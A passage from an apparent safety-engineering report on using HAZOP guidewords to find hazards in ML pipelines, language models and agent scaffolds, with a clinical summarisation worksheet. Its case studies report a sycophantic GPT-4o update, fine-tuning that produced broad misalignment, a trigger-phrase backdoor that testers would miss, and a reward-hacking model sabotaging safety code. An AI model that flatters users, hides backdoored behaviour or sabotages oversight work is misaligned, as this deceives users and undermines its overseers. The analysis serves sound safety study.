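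In a network of up to five layers, each layer is a node. In a larger one, such as YOLO, the analyst groups layers into blocks by function, and each block is a node. One entry for feature extraction concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. If it is too large, some units may output zero for every input and stop learning. This is a real fault with a known remedy, but the node's intent is vague because nobody can say in advance which features the block should extract. An analyst would mostly infer that extraction was wrong from wrong answers at the end. Another entry gives too few layers as a cause and more layers as the remedy, which is general advice that would apply equally to networks built for other tasks.

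### From one level to the next

The levels are useful together because a deviation at one can cause a deviation at another. For example, "wrong setting" is a deviation at the hyperparameter node in the lifecycle. Inside the network, the same mistake causes wrong extraction, which leads to wrong outputs. At the system level, those outputs are misclassifications that can lead to a crash. An analyst who follows this chain knows which setting to check.

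To find such links systematically, Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching guidewords. "No localisation" in the lifecycle and "no action" at the system level share a word, so the analyst should ask whether one causes the other. But causes and effects often have different guidewords. A WRONG label could plausibly lead to NO action, for example, and matching would not suggest that link. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that experts choose guidewords subjectively and that the matching rule handles only the ideal case in which the words are identical.

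Their second suggestion is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Suppose experts judge that 10% of training sets have serious labelling errors. They also judge that a network trained on such a set has a 60% chance of low accuracy, against 5% otherwise. The overall chance of low accuracy is

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.105

and if testers find low accuracy, the probability that bad labels are present is 0.06 ÷ 0.105, or about 57%. These numbers are invented, and those in the paper are also only illustrative. Its authors regard the practical use of Bayesian networks in HILLS as an open problem.

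Qi and colleagues write that HILLS "aims to exhaustively cover all potential hazards", but the published example falls well short of that. It has no node for testing the network before release, and it includes localisation in the lifecycle although the robot does that while swimming. The worksheets use words such as "imprecise" and "attacked" that are on neither list of guidewords, so a reader can't count the cells. Qi and colleagues also say that analysts can stop before the innermost level once they have found and mitigated all the hazards, but the analysts would need some other way to know they had found them all. The paper's tables are excerpts from a longer analysis, so some of these gaps may be smaller in the full version. The case study shows how to use the method, but it doesn't show how many of the hazards the method finds, because it doesn't compare the results with an independent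 list.

### Guidewords for data

Most of the lifecycle nodes handle data, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, has a much more detailed vocabulary for that. The latest edition of its *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) lists 24 properties that data may need for a system to be safe, including completeness, accuracy, timeliness, traceability (someone can link the data to its source) and fidelity (how well it represents the real thing). The hazard is usually the loss of one of these properties, and whether a property is lost depends on the use. For example, a map accurate enough for hikers may not be accurate enough for a submarine.

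In the previous edition, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025) assigned each property guidewords such as "loss", "partial loss", "incorrect", "too late" and "insufficient". The 23 properties and their guidewords make about 130 combinations, which a team would go through for each dataset that matters. For the robot's training pictures, "partial loss of fidelity" might prompt someone to point out that the photographer took them all in clear water.

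The list has grown because teams missed things. In a 2020 HAZOP that used the guidance's own guidewords, the facilitator realised that the team had overlooked several failure modes. One was overload, as in an earlier case where a faulty transceiver filled a data link with random noise and several messages per second passed the receivers' error checks by chance. The team had also not considered what would happen if a system correctly rejected bad data for a long time. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's list now includes a "Goldilocks" property, for data that is neither too much nor too little, and in 2026 the club added clarity, for data that exists but is hidden from the people who need it. The club describes the list as non-exhaustive.

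The guidance also makes only limited claims about language models. In an earlier edition, the Safety-Critical Systems Club judged that most of the hazards identified for these models were societal, system-level or algorithmic, and therefore outside the guidance's scope. The 2026 edition has chapters on AI and machine learning and includes plans for further work on language models.

### A table for a language model

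In principle, the same approach works for a language model. The table below uses four stages and simplified intents. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually of the answers the developer wants. A reward signal is a score for each answer the model produces during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.

| Node and intent | Guideword | Deviation | Possible consequence |
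|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: varied text that the developer has chosen and filtered | PART OF | Little text in some languages | Unreliable answers for people who use them |
| | AS WELL AS | The text includes questions from later tests | Test scores overstate the model's ability |
| | PERTURBED | An outsider has planted documents | A hidden phrase triggers harmful behaviour |
| Fine-tuning: correct examples of the wanted answers | MORE | Too many passes over the examples | The model repeats them and loses other skills |
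| | PART OF | No examples of refusing a request | The model helps with dangerous tasks |
| | WRONG | Example programs contain security flaws | The model writes insecure programs |
| Reward signal: higher scores for better answers | REVERSE | A sign error in the program | Training favours the worst answers |
| | AS WELL AS | A second score joins the first | The first score has less influence |
| | OTHER THAN | The score rewards agreement, not quality | Flattery |
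| Release testing: a result for every behaviour that should block release | NO | No test for one such behaviour | The developer releases a model that has it |
| | LATE | Results arrive after release | Users meet the problem first |
| | OTHER THAN | Testers measure popularity in its place | A popular but harmful model passes |

Every row is specific enough to act on. For example, a developer can search the training text for test questions or check the sign of the reward in an afternoon. But the table was easier to write in 2026 than it would have been in 2024, because several rows describe things that happened in between. Two well-documented cases test how much of the table a team could have written in advance.

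### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, giving answers that pleased users at the expense of honesty or good sense. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

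OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

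For example, the primary score might rate an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honesty |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 | Honesty |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 | Flattery |

If two new signals each gave 20% of the weight to what users like, either would be harmless alone, but together they would tip training towards flattery. This is similar to the reactor in which two 6% changes are dangerous only when combined.

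A team could have written most of this down before the release. Flattery was a known risk, since OpenAI's published principles for its models explicitly discourage it and staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Applying "partial loss of fidelity" to the thumbs-up ratings leads quite directly to the idea that people sometimes reward an answer because it agrees with them. The NO row under release testing matches what happened even more closely, because OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy.

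The reward-signal rows match less well than they seem to, because OpenAI added the second signal on purpose. If the stated intent of the node was to combine the primary score with user ratings, there was no deviation, and AS WELL AS would have prompted the team to look for a third, unintended signal. The row applies only if the team takes the old process as its baseline, or states the intent as "higher scores for better answers" and asks whether the new process meets it. A team reviewing a change could do either. But someone would still have to measure the weight at which the danger begins, because the row doesn't give it.

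A complete table might not have changed the decision either. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because test results were good and a small group of users had liked it in a trial. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

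In the second case, the consequence was much harder to foresee. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without disclosing the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the researchers classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

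Control experiments narrowed down the cause. The problem did not develop in a model fine-tuned on secure code, or in one trained on the same flawed code after the researchers rewrote the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. In a further experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model misbehaved broadly only when the phrase was present, so testers who didn't know it would have found nothing wrong.

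Other researchers soon produced the effect in other ways. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. They produced it at rates of up to 40%, and saw it in a model with only half a billion weights. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. When they later asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

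The table lists the deviation in the first experiment as "Example programs contain security flaws", and a careful team might have written that row in 2020. The consequence in the same row is that the model writes insecure programs, which is true and is what most engineers would have written. Almost nobody would have added that the model might praise the enslavement of humanity. Betley and colleagues found this effect by accident. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising a range of possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. A team of experts could therefore have identified the right deviation, discussed it honestly and still missed this consequence, so the fifth premise of the coverage argument fails.

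A chemical engineer can use chemistry to work out what a reactor will do with "too little A". Developers don't yet have an equivalent theory for predicting a model's behaviour from its training examples. There has been some progress. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) found a pattern of activity inside the models that was associated with villainous characters and became stronger in the misaligned models. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment. Monitoring the pattern might give early warning, but researchers found it only after they had discovered the misalignment.

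A more general row might have helped. If the intent of fine-tuning includes "and changes nothing else", AS WELL AS gives the deviation "behaviour also changes outside the task". A team can write this without knowing what will change, and the obvious action is to run the full set of behavioural tests after every fine-tuning, however narrow. Like OTHER THAN, the row doesn't specify which behaviours to test. The tests would probably still have caught the model with no trigger phrase, because its misaligned answers were frequent and easy to recognise.

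### When every stage goes to plan

The researchers deliberately included insecure code in their dataset. A company might do the same for a good reason, such as building a tool that generates flawed programs for training security staff. Its data would be complete and accurately labelled, and its settings would be correct. A team could examine every cell of the lifecycle and correctly find no deviation, yet the model could still give malicious advice about money or marriage.

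A full lifecycle table can therefore support the claim that the developer looked for mistakes made during development, such as poisoned documents, wrong labels, bugs in the reward and missing tests. It does not show what the process produces when nobody makes a mistake. The Safety-Critical Systems Club recognises part of this gap in a separate objective, which requires organisations to investigate "emergent and unanticipated effects due to data". The objective is sensible, but the team has to meet it by studying the finished system.

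A defender of the approach can reply that industry assures many products by controlling how it makes them. A factory can't test every antibiotic tablet, because the test destroys the tablet. Instead, it fixes and monitors the ingredients, temperature and mixing time, and tests a sample from each batch. It can sell the tablets without a complete theory of the human body. Welders similarly follow a qualified procedure because a weld that looks sound may be cracked inside.

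The reply is right about a large class of faults, and good process control also makes recovery easier. OpenAI could withdraw its update within about a day because the previous version was still available. But the controls on a tablet factory work because earlier trials showed that tablets made this way are safe, and each new batch closely resembles those tested. A developer that changes the recipe can't rely on the old results in the same way. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, each with new training, and concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

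A developer could work more like the tablet factory by changing less at a time, keeping to a training recipe whose models it has tested thoroughly, and using guidewords to look for departures from that recipe. It would also need to know how large a departure could be before the old tests stopped applying. In Betley and colleagues' control experiment, the flawed programs in the training data stayed the same, but adding a reason for them to the user's request was enough to prevent the broad misbehaviour.

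## What could serve as nodes, flows and design intent in a language model?

A developer can control every stage of training and still not know how the finished model will behave, so a guideword argument would also have to cover the model itself. No HAZOP of a frontier language model appears to have been published. A search of preprints found none, but it could have missed a study, and a company may have done one privately. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among strategies for building safe systems around language models. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, instead used ChatGPT to help people find the causes of hazards in a simple system. Qi and colleagues came closest, treating blocks of layers in an image-recognition network as nodes at the innermost level of their analysis.

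To try this, a team would first have to choose its nodes. Here is how four candidates do on the four tests of a decomposition.

| Candidate nodes | Do they exist before the analysis? | Does influence follow listed connections? | Is there an independent intent? | Do they stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers and attention heads | Yes | Yes, but nearly everything connects | Only for the arithmetic | Yes, for one version |
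| Features and circuits | No, researchers extract them | Only in part | No | No, they vary with the prompt |
| The whole model | Yes | Yes | Only for a narrow task | Yes, for one version |
| A list of tasks | No, somebody has to write it | No, all tasks share the same weights | Often | No, users keep adding tasks |

### Layers and attention heads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Attention heads in each layer bring in information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a score for each token that could come next.

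Engineers chose these parts, and the program that runs the model lists all of them, whereas a plant drawing may omit a temporary hose.

The connections are also known, but there are too many to narrow a search. In a model with 60 layers, there are 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 pairs in which the earlier layer can directly affect the later one, whereas ten plant nodes in a row have nine connections. In a plant built like a language model, every vessel would empty into one shared pipe, and every later vessel would draw from it.

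The third test is the main obstacle, as it was for image networks. Nobody specified what layer 30 should write after the word "patient", so researchers can only observe what it does write. Gurnee and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and read out which words each layer's numbers made more likely. The intermediate result 21 reached the top of the list about 70% of the way through the layers, 42 followed a little later, and the answer, 49, came first only in the final layers. If 42 had appeared in different layers, that would have been surprising, but it would not have been a deviation from design intent.

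Engineers can state in advance one design intent for a model's layers, which is to compute the same numbers as a trusted copy of the model. A team could apply guidewords to that intent and find corrupted files, weights rounded too coarsely or a faulty chip. This would be a useful check on whether the computer runs the model correctly, but it would not cover errors made by a model that is running correctly, such as inventing a patient's allergy.

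### More concepts than numbers

Examining single numbers within a layer doesn't help much, because one number is often used to represent several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction instead of its own number.

Two numbers, treated as a point on a page, can show how this works. Three concepts, A, B and C, get directions 120 degrees apart. When a concept is active, the model moves the point one unit in that concept's direction. To read a concept back, the model measures how far the point lies along that direction and ignores negative results.

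| Active concepts | Stored point | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one concept is active, the model recovers it perfectly. When two are active, it recovers the right pair at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. The method therefore works only while few concepts are active at once. Thousands of numbers leave room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another.

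To find the directions, researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate part of a layer while using only a few of its own many units at a time. Each unit is a "feature", and people can often give it a name, such as "drug names" or "text in French". Features look much more like nodes than layers do.

### Tracing a circuit

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic introduced a way to draw connections between features, known as circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts it to models that also process images, and explains the steps. The researcher picks a prompt, runs the model, and freezes the parts of the calculation that are not simple sums at the values they took on that prompt. The nodes of the resulting "attribution graph" are the input tokens, the features active at each layer and position, and the scores for the next token. Because only sums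 remain, the contributions add up exactly:

input to a feature = sum of the contributions from all earlier nodes

Suppose a feature receives a total of 4.0, and three named features supply 2.5, 1.0 and −0.3, which sum to 3.2. Part of the missing 0.8 may come from something the transcoder failed to imitate, which the graph carries in an "error node". According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the graph reproduces the original model exactly on its prompt because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoders miss. The paper also reports that removing the error nodes from one set of such graphs severely disrupts the model.

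Like OTHER THAN, error nodes make the list complete by definition and tell the analyst nothing about what is in them.

Researchers then prune the graph so that people can read it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the final score and the connections that account for 95%. The researchers chose these cut-offs, which do not measure how much of the model anyone understands. The pruned graph leaves out up to a fifth of the features' effect on that one token.

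The graphs also leave out part of the flow. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that the method freezes attention, so a graph can show what an attention head carried from an earlier word but not why the head attended to that word. If a model copied the wrong patient's allergy because it attended to the wrong paragraph, the graph would not show why it attended there.

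Each circuit-tracing graph covers a single prompt, and another prompt activates other features. A 300-word medical note is about 400 tokens, and a full account would need a graph for each token. A clinic with 200 consultations a day would need 80,000 graphs daily, and people would still have to interpret and group the features in them. Circuit tracing is far better suited to investigating one puzzling answer than to surveying everything a model might do.

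### The J-space

In a paper published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's chance of producing each token in the vocabulary, then or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives each token a direction. The part of the model's activity that a few of these directions can describe is the "J-space", named after the Jacobian, a table of such sensitivities.

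One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this kind of test on three Claude models and measured the size of the J-space.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
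| Share of the variation in a layer's numbers that lies in the J-space | Never more than 10% |
| Token directions meaningfully active at one time | About 25 |
| Swaps of a hidden intermediate step that gave the predicted answer, over 50 prompts | 54% on Haiku 4.5, 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Swaps of one concept that gave the predicted answer, across 16 kinds of question | 76 of 192, or 101 of 192 with a stronger swap |

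The first row makes the J-space look less important than it is. In another test with 90 prompts, the researchers split their representation of each hidden step into a J-space part and the remainder. Swapping the small J-space part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the much larger remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when they held the J-space fixed. For this kind of reasoning, much of the information that determines the answer seems to pass through the J-space, which is small and partly readable.

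Other behaviour bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The equivalent in a plant would be a second pipe that isn't on the drawing. A team that used J-space words as nodes could examine "language of the passage" thoroughly and still have no node for the route that produces the continuation.

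Gurnee and colleagues call their method approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that fit in one token, which would exclude "penicillin allergy", though they describe extensions. The method is still an advance for anyone looking for warning signs. In safety tests, the readout sometimes contained words such as "fake" even though the model's answers didn't mention that it was being tested.

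### Found structure and designed structure

Even a complete map of a model's features that held for every prompt would lack the design intent behind a plant drawing. An engineer draws line A because the reactor needs liquid A, so the pipe has a purpose from the start and can fail to serve it. A researcher labels a feature "drug names" after looking at the texts that activate it. If it also responds to the names of planets, the researcher changes the label to "drug names and planets". The feature can't fail in the way the pipe can, because its label is based on what it does.

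The best reply to this is that nobody designed the human body either. Doctors got normal ranges for blood sugar by measuring healthy people, and they treat departures from those ranges as warnings. Researchers could likewise record the activity of a model's features while it gives good answers and look for unusual activity later. This might well detect changes in a model after an update.

However, doctors can tell who is healthy without the blood test. For a model, somebody would first need an independent way to recognise good answers, which puts the design intent back at the output. A flaw present from the beginning would also fall within the normal range, so if a model had always flattered its users, flattery would count as normal.

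### One node: summarising a consultation

The simplest decomposition has a single node, the whole model, with a prompt going in and text coming out. If the model has no tools, little besides the prompt, the weights and the random choices made during generation can influence the text. The node's boundary is clear and existed before any analysis, and the node stays fixed as long as the supplier doesn't change the version. The analysis then depends on whether somebody can state the design intent.

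A HAZOP team can state the design intent for a narrow task. Suppose a clinic uses a language model to turn the transcript of each consultation into a note. In one consultation, a woman of 58 describes tightness in her chest that began two weeks ago, comes on when she climbs stairs and eases with rest. She started a new tablet a month ago and is allergic to penicillin. The intent is that the note should contain everything from the consultation that matters for her care, and nothing else. The team takes "content of the note" as the parameter.

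| Guideword | Deviation in the content | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| NO | The note has headings but no text | The next doctor has no record |
| MORE | Small talk fills two pages | The reader overlooks the allergy |
| LESS | "Chest symptoms", with no further detail | Nobody can judge the urgency |
| AS WELL AS | "Non-smoker", though nobody mentioned smoking (fabrication) | The next doctor underestimates her risk of heart disease |
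| PART OF | The allergy is missing (omission) | Another doctor prescribes penicillin |
| REVERSE | Rest brings the tightness on | A needless emergency admission |
| OTHER THAN | The note describes another patient's consultation | Two patients have false records |
| EARLY | The tightness began two months ago | The condition looks stable |
| LATE | The tightness began yesterday | The doctor overlooks two weeks of symptoms |
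| BEFORE | The tightness came before the new tablet | The doctor misses a possible side effect |
| AFTER | Had she taken the tablet only after the tightness began, the note would have it the other way round | The doctor stops a tablet that she needs |

Every row makes sense, and a clinician can say why it matters. The method works here because the transcript is a baseline that doesn't depend on the model. Let T be the set of facts in the transcript that belong in the note, and S the set of statements in the note. The omissions are T \ S, the facts missing from the note, and the fabrications are S \ T. If T has 20 facts, the note has 19 statements and 18 match, the model left out two facts (10% of T) and made up one statement (about 5% of S). Clinicians still have to agree on which facts belong in T, but they can do so before they see the note.

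Measurements of these deviations vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites rates of hallucination (content that the source doesn't support) from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of the range could come from whether studies count sentences or whole notes. If 1.5% of sentences contain an invention and the errors are independent, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is 1 − 0.985³⁰, or about 36%. The same model could then have a rate of 1.5% per sentence or 36% per note. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

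The published categories don't match the guidewords exactly. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a blocked artery, and found hallucination rates of 23% to 25% in four models. About 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side for the vessel, and about 31% concerned which vessel the doctors had reopened. Most of these are probably substitutions, which belong under OTHER THAN. One summary classified a successful procedure as unsuccessful, which is REVERSE. Another mentioned an artery that the findings didn't contain, which is AS WELL AS. These errors need different safeguards, because a program can check left and right against the source much more easily than it can recognise an unsupported remark.

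Omissions get less attention than hallucinations but may be more common. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports rates of both for advice on treating strokes, a harder task than summarising. Models working alone hallucinated in 33.6% of cases on average and omitted something in 38.5%. When several model instances shared the work, the rates fell to 20.6% and 24.5%. A doctor checking a note will probably notice a false statement more easily than a missing one, so PART OF (omissions) deserves at least as much of a team's time as AS WELL AS (hallucinations).

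Doctors make these errors too. In an older study, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers scored notes for patients moving out of the emergency department. Doctors' notes fell short of the top score for correctness in 14 of 150 ratings, and the model's notes did so in 52 of 150. Completeness scores were much closer, averaging 4.16 out of 5 for doctors' notes and 4.00 for the model's. A clinic can therefore set a tolerable rate for each deviation based on how often it occurs in current practice.

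Working backward from a deviation to its cause, the other half of a HAZOP, works less well. The team can find causes outside the node, such as a poor microphone or two people talking at once. For causes inside the node, the team can write little more than "model error", as the lane-keeping analysts did for their camera network. The thrombectomy study suggests that models confuse the words for sides and vessels because reports repeat them so often. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

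Even in this simple example, coverage depends on the choice of parameters. A note could contain every fact and no inventions but still open with the patient's anxiety, leading the next doctor to take her chest symptoms less seriously. No row above covers this problem unless the team adds "emphasis" as a parameter.

### When the task is anything a user may ask

Suppose the same model is a general assistant, and a user wants a toast for his sister's wedding. The toast should leave out her first marriage and can include a few harmless inventions, so PART OF and AS WELL AS no longer describe faults. If the next user wants a summary of a contract, omissions and additions are faults again. The team therefore has to interpret the guidewords for each request instead of once for the node. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

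One node with five parameters and eleven guidewords has only 55 cells, which a team could finish in three to six hours at the pace Primatech suggests. The team could then report that it had examined 100% of the cells, even though hundreds of millions of people use the system for a very wide range of purposes. Guiochet warns that HAZOP results may be questionable when the boundary of a study is too vast or poorly defined, and that warning applies to a boundary this broad.

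### Can published behaviour documents supply the intent?

Two developers have tried to write down how a general model should behave. OpenAI did so in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The rules below these values have different levels of authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the previous structure, distinguishes hard rules that nobody outside the company can override from defaults that users and developers can change.

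OpenAI also sets a standard for its rules that is close to what a HAZOP team needs. Given a realistic prompt, one reader should be able to write an answer that another recognises as clearly following or breaking the rules. The guidewords work where a rule meets this standard. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer supplies the plan, while the violating answer begins with ethical questions for the user to address first, which fits the guideword AS WELL AS.

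Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes a newer example. A user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The right response is to ask whether to add a note about the allergy. Ordering without mentioning the allergy is a PART OF deviation, and adding the note without asking is an AS WELL AS deviation. A tester could score any model on this case.

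Mowshowitz complains, however, that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI says that it chooses examples near important boundaries. If Mowshowitz is right, the baseline is clearest in easy cases, where a team needs it least. He also points out that the five values often conflict. The fuel hose has a limit of 3 bar, but the Model Spec has no figure for how much risk is acceptable for a given amount of help. A team could write "LESS care" in a worksheet and still disagree about whether a given answer was an instance of it.

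Part of the design intent is missing because the user supplies it. OpenAI wants its models to work out what people mean and value, and to consider what they might want on reflection. The set point of this node therefore changes with every conversation, and often nobody has written it down. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed guidance on style in October, reasoning that style should follow each user's preferences. This is sensible for users, but it means the guidewords MORE and LESS have no common baseline when applied to length.

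The chain of authority creates another difficulty, because a model can depart from one party's intent by following another's. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI recognised that a model might cause harm simply by following instructions, for example by giving advice that helps with a violent act. Such advice would match the user's intent but violate OpenAI's rules, so a worksheet would need to record whose intent each row refers to.

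The document also changes, and the version before October's was dated 18 August. OpenAI says it usually aims to keep the text zero to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. Some departures from the text are therefore faults, while others occur because the models haven't yet been trained to behave as planned, and an assessor outside the company can't always tell which is which.

OpenAI uses its Model Spec as a kind of grid. It wants the Spec to be a complete list of the high-level policies that matter for evaluation, and in March 2026 it released tests meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. A high score would show that the model behaved well on a few cases per statement, but it would be little evidence about behaviour that no statement mentions. OpenAI itself says it does not claim to be able to write down everything that matters.

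Anthropic describes its vision for its model's values and behaviour in a document it calls a constitution. The current version seems to be the one from January 2026, introduced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). In the preface to *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on that vision, but adds that the model's actual behaviour might not always match it. The constitution applies to the general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

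Anthropic's reason for the rewrite bears on the third premise, because a finite list of rules had left gaps. The 2023 version contained more specific instructions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Claude struggled to apply them to new situations and could go wrong where an instruction didn't specify how to answer. The new version relies more on principles and judgement, though it keeps some hard constraints. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) gives the example of a ban on help with biological weapons.

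Principles cover what specific rules miss, much as the guideword OTHER THAN covers deviations that the other guidewords miss. "Act wisely" applies to every request, but it is hard to say in advance which answers would violate it. Testers can check the ban on weapons help, but it covers a small part of what the model does. Anthropic may well be right to rely mostly on principles, since it aims for good behaviour in unfamiliar situations and not an easy audit. But a team looking for deviations has its clearest baseline in the few hard constraints and a much vaguer one everywhere else.

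### A list of tasks

If one intent can't cover everything, the team could split the model's work into tasks, such as summarising, translating, programming and giving health advice, and write an intent for each. This can work for a single task, as it does for medical summaries, and writing a worksheet for each of 200 tasks is a large but possible project.

Developers didn't build the model task by task, so the analysts have to write the list of tasks themselves or derive it from records of what users ask. Records are better because they include requests the analysts wouldn't have imagined, but they only cover past use. OpenAI writes that real use has a "long tail" of contexts and edge cases that appear only at scale. If 200 tasks covered 99% of 100 million requests a day, a million requests a day would have no node. Many requests also belong to several nodes, as when someone wants a letter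 from a landlord translated and then asks whether to sue.

Tasks do worst on the second test, because they all use the same weights. In Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiment, the deviation would be in the programming node and the malicious answers would appear in the personal-advice node, with no connection drawn between the two. A team could add that connection now that it is known. For the other pairs, the team would have to assume that a change to any task can affect any other. With 200 tasks, that makes 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs to test after each round of training.

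A clinic can avoid most of this by using the model only to summarise consultations, and a HAZOP of that summariser would be worth doing. But the underlying model can still do other tasks. If a patient asks during the consultation how much of a medicine to give her grandson, her question appears in the transcript, and the model may answer it in the note. Limiting the model to summaries requires ordinary software that controls its inputs and checks its outputs.

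## Can an AI agent's components and tool calls serve as nodes?

Because people design an agent's scaffold, the software around its model, a HAZOP team can look for nodes there instead of inside the model. How well this works depends mostly on whether the scaffold or the model decides which step comes next.

### The parts of a scaffold

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a reference design for agents in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on them. A planner, which can be a language model or a fixed policy, breaks the user's goal into steps, and the model or a coordinating program picks each action. The tools can search the web, run code, query a database or send an email. Their results go into the context, the text the model reads before its next choice, and some may stay in memory. The agent stops when it reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

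Permissions determine how much damage a wrong action can do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) lists them as "roles and access controls" in a risk framework from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech.

Here is how a team might treat these parts as nodes for an agent that helps a shop's customers.

| Part | Possible intent | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
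| Prompt | States the shop's current refund policy | OTHER THAN: last year's policy |
| Model | Picks a suitable next action | Unclear, because nobody has listed the suitable actions |
| Planner | Lists every step that the goal needs | PART OF: no step to confirm the customer's identity |
| Memory | Keeps facts from this customer's conversations | AS WELL AS: another customer's address |
| Tools | Return the record with the requested number | OTHER THAN: a different record |
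| Permissions | Allow the agent to read orders | MORE: the agent can also delete them |

Most of these intents are about as precise as a pump's flow rate. The exception is the model's intent, which is less precise for the same reasons that made the model hard to analyse as a single node.

A tool can also be too broad to be a good node. Khoo and colleagues point out that a single connector to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, lets an agent read proposed changes and commit new code. They therefore analyse capabilities, such as "code execution" or "business transactions", instead of individual tools. Their framework has 20 elements (components, design features and capabilities), three ways of failing and nine kinds of hazard, which gives 540 combinations.

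This grid resembles a HAZOP team's, and some of its cells are equally meaningless. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only the risks that academic research or industry cases support. This makes the register easier to defend to a sceptical manager, but it also removes any hazard that nobody has yet seen or studied. A HAZOP team would keep such a hazard if it found the deviation credible.

### A fixed workflow for customer email

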